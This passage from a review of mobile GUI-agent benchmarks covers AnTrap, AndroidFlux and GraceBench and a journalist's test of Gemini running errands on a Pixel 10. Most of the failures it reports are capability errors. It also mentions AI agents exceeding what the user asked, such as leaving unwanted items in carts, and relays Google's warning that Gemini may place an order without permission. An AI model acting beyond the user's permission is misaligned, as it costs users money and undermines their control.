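The AnTrap team did more to address this objection. Before designing the traps, they ran three agents on 600 everyday tasks in more than 30 apps on physical phones. Two authors reviewed every recorded step and sorted the problems into the ten types. Later, annotators checked whether each task was still possible with its trap and whether the trap could plausibly occur in real use. Of the tasks, 91% passed, and the team revised the rest.

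This is good evidence that such problems occur, but it doesn't show how often. The paper doesn't say how many of the 600 attempts each problem affected, although the annotators marked them step by step. AndroidReality lets researchers adjust how severe a disturbance is, but Liu and colleagues report results for only one setting of each. Some of those settings are mild. In one disturbance the emulator loses 8% of taps, and in another it delays 15% of them by 1.5 seconds.

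The frequency matters because both tests put a disturbance in every attempt. If trouble of this kind affects a share *q* of real attempts, and it is as harmful as in the test, the expected success rate is

undisturbed rate − *q* × drop

For GUI-Owl-7B in AndroidReality, this gives 60.7% if one attempt in five is disturbed and 48.3% if all of them are. The right value of *q* depends on the disturbance and the user. An app asks for a rating occasionally, but someone who has chosen large text has it in every attempt.

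The other two tests avoid the objection by inventing no disturbances at all.

### AndroidFlux: taking over after a real mistake

*AndroidFlux* starts from mistakes that agents made on their own on AndroidWorld. Six models each attempted 112 tasks, and people reviewed all 672 recordings step by step to find the first error in each. The reviewers kept 80 cases. A program built on Gemini Flash 3.0 found another 312, and about 91% of the steps it marks as errors really are errors.

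In 35 of the 80 cases, the agent took a wrong route. In one, it had to open 29 October in a calendar but moved on to November, although the date was on the screen. In 27 cases, the agent chose the right control but got the wrong result, such as a timer set to 16 minutes 63 seconds instead of 16 minutes 35 seconds. In the other 18, it repeated something that had already failed.

The harness restores the phone to the moment after the error and hands it to the agent under test. The agent receives the earlier steps as if they were its own and isn't told that anything is wrong. To separate the effect of the error from the effect of taking over someone else's work, the harness also starts agents one step before the error. These are the success rates on the 312 cases:

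| Agent | From the beginning | One step before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| MobileRun, using Gemini Flash 3.0 | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |

GUI-Owl-7B lost 29 points, 16 of them before the error happened. It had to continue from another model's history, with fewer steps left, at a point where that model was about to fail. The two newer Gemini models lost almost nothing. Scores from a clean start don't predict these losses, since GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost level in the first column and 14 points apart in the last.

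The MobileRun framework makes the agent reassess the screen and replan. It raised Gemini Flash 3.0's score after an error from 39.7% to 67.0%. But it also raised the model's score from a clean start by 34 points, so its benefit isn't specific to errors.

AndroidFlux also compares two ways to help an agent after an error: returning the phone to its state before the error, or leaving the error in place and carrying out one good next action for the agent. Across 18 agents, going back raised success by 8.8 points when the agent had taken at most three steps before the error, but by 3.4 when it had taken seven or more. The good action made no real difference after early errors (−1.0) and added 5.9 points after late ones. Early in a task, an agent loses little by starting again, but later it mainly needs to get past the obstacle.

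These tests cover only first errors that later actions can repair. They leave out permanent errors, such as sending a message to the wrong person, which do the most harm on an ordinary phone.

### GraceBench: successes with detours

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on physical phones with live apps, mostly Chinese ones such as the video app Douyin and the map app Amap. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a short request and once with step-by-step instructions, for a total of 3,718 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 15 actions.

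The team first mapped each app, covering 2,909 screens in all. A model then labelled every step in a video of each attempt as following a valid route to the goal, changing nothing, leaving the route, or returning to it.

Of the 1,294 successful attempts, 663 (51.2%) included a detour or a loop. Ordinary scoring counts these the same as attempts without either. Many of the detours were presumably harmless, such as opening the wrong tab and going back, but a detour in a shopping app could leave an unwanted item in the cart.

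The 51.2% figure depends on how accurate the model's labels are and how complete the map is. People labelled 3,487 of the steps without seeing the model's answers, and their agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.80 for detours and 0.87 for loops. That is good for single steps, but small errors add up over an attempt. If the model wrongly marked 2% of good steps as detours, it would find a detour in 13% of flawless seven-step attempts. A valid route can also be labelled a detour if the map doesn't include it.

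GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9% with both kinds of instruction, but the lowest recovery rate, returning to the route after 56–58% of its detours. UI-TARS-1.5-7B returned after 79–80% but solved only 10–15% of the tasks. These recovery rates are hard to compare because GPT-5.6 Sol left the route much less often, and a model that avoids the easy mistakes has only the harder ones to recover from. AndroidFlux tests recovery better because it gives every agent the same mistakes.

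Step-by-step instructions reduced detours but didn't increase success. The models solved 639 tasks with them and 655 without, so working out the steps was not the agents' main problem.

### Gemini on Pixel phones

People now use such agents on their own phones. Google's assistant Gemini can operate some apps through the screen, and an update on 10 November 2026 brought the feature to the Pixel 10 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*). The beta version also became available in the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Gemini works inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*).

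A journalist at Android Authority tried it on a Pixel 10 later that month. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, describes three errands:

| App | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Find rides to the airport and say whether prices are unusually high | Gemini listed the options with their prices and reported no surge pricing |
| Blinkit (groceries) | Add a few items to the cart | Satisfactory after some back-and-forth |
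| Zomato (restaurant delivery) | Repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier | Satisfactory after some back-and-forth |

*外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Singh's test, lists Gemini's errors in more detail. When Singh wanted to reorder only the coffee, Gemini put the whole old order in the cart. It swiped too far on a wheel for choosing a delivery time. It also picked some wrong groceries and unwanted substitutes until Singh told it to go by past purchases.

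With the time wheel, as with the 16 minutes 63 seconds in AndroidFlux, the agent finds the right control but sets the wrong value. The coffee instruction, however, is ambiguous, because "Repeat my order" could mean the whole order. A benchmark would normally remove that ambiguity or, like MobileWorld, test whether the agent asks for clarification.

Singh had to give Gemini permission for each app at the start, correct it during the task, and take over at the end, because Gemini leaves the payment to the user. The user would catch the extra items at that point only by reading the cart carefully. 林 notes that Google warns Gemini may still make mistakes, such as placing an order without permission.

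It is less clear how much control the user has during a task. Singh writes that the user can stop the task or take over on the preview page. 林 wrote on 28 November that, according to Google's help page, Pixel 10 owners could stop a task but not yet take it over.

These interventions make it hard to compare the errands with benchmark scores. AndroidWorld would count a cart with the whole old order as a failure, while for Singh it was an annoyance that one more instruction could fix. But benchmarks don't count the user's time, and an agent that needs supervision throughout may not save any.

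Singh's three errands show which failures occur but not how often. Even three perfect results would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 63% of the time would still complete three errands in a row about once in 20 tries. The errands were also not a random sample, since a journalist picks apps that the feature supports and tasks that make a good article.

Figures from an agent's maker can have the opposite weakness, because they may cover many attempts but come from a test the maker designed. Alibaba reports that Qwen-UI-Agent scored 92.2% on the company's own physical-phone test, but this doesn't show how often the agent would succeed with customers' requests.

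Other consumer agents provide less evidence about phone control because they don't operate the phone. According to *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse each run on their own virtual machine. Duet can work while the phone is off, and it asks for confirmation before it sends a message or signs a document. But it can't change the phone's system settings, and some services, including Amazon, don't support it. Because agents like this don't encounter pop-ups on the user's screen, their results can't be used to judge how well a model handles them.
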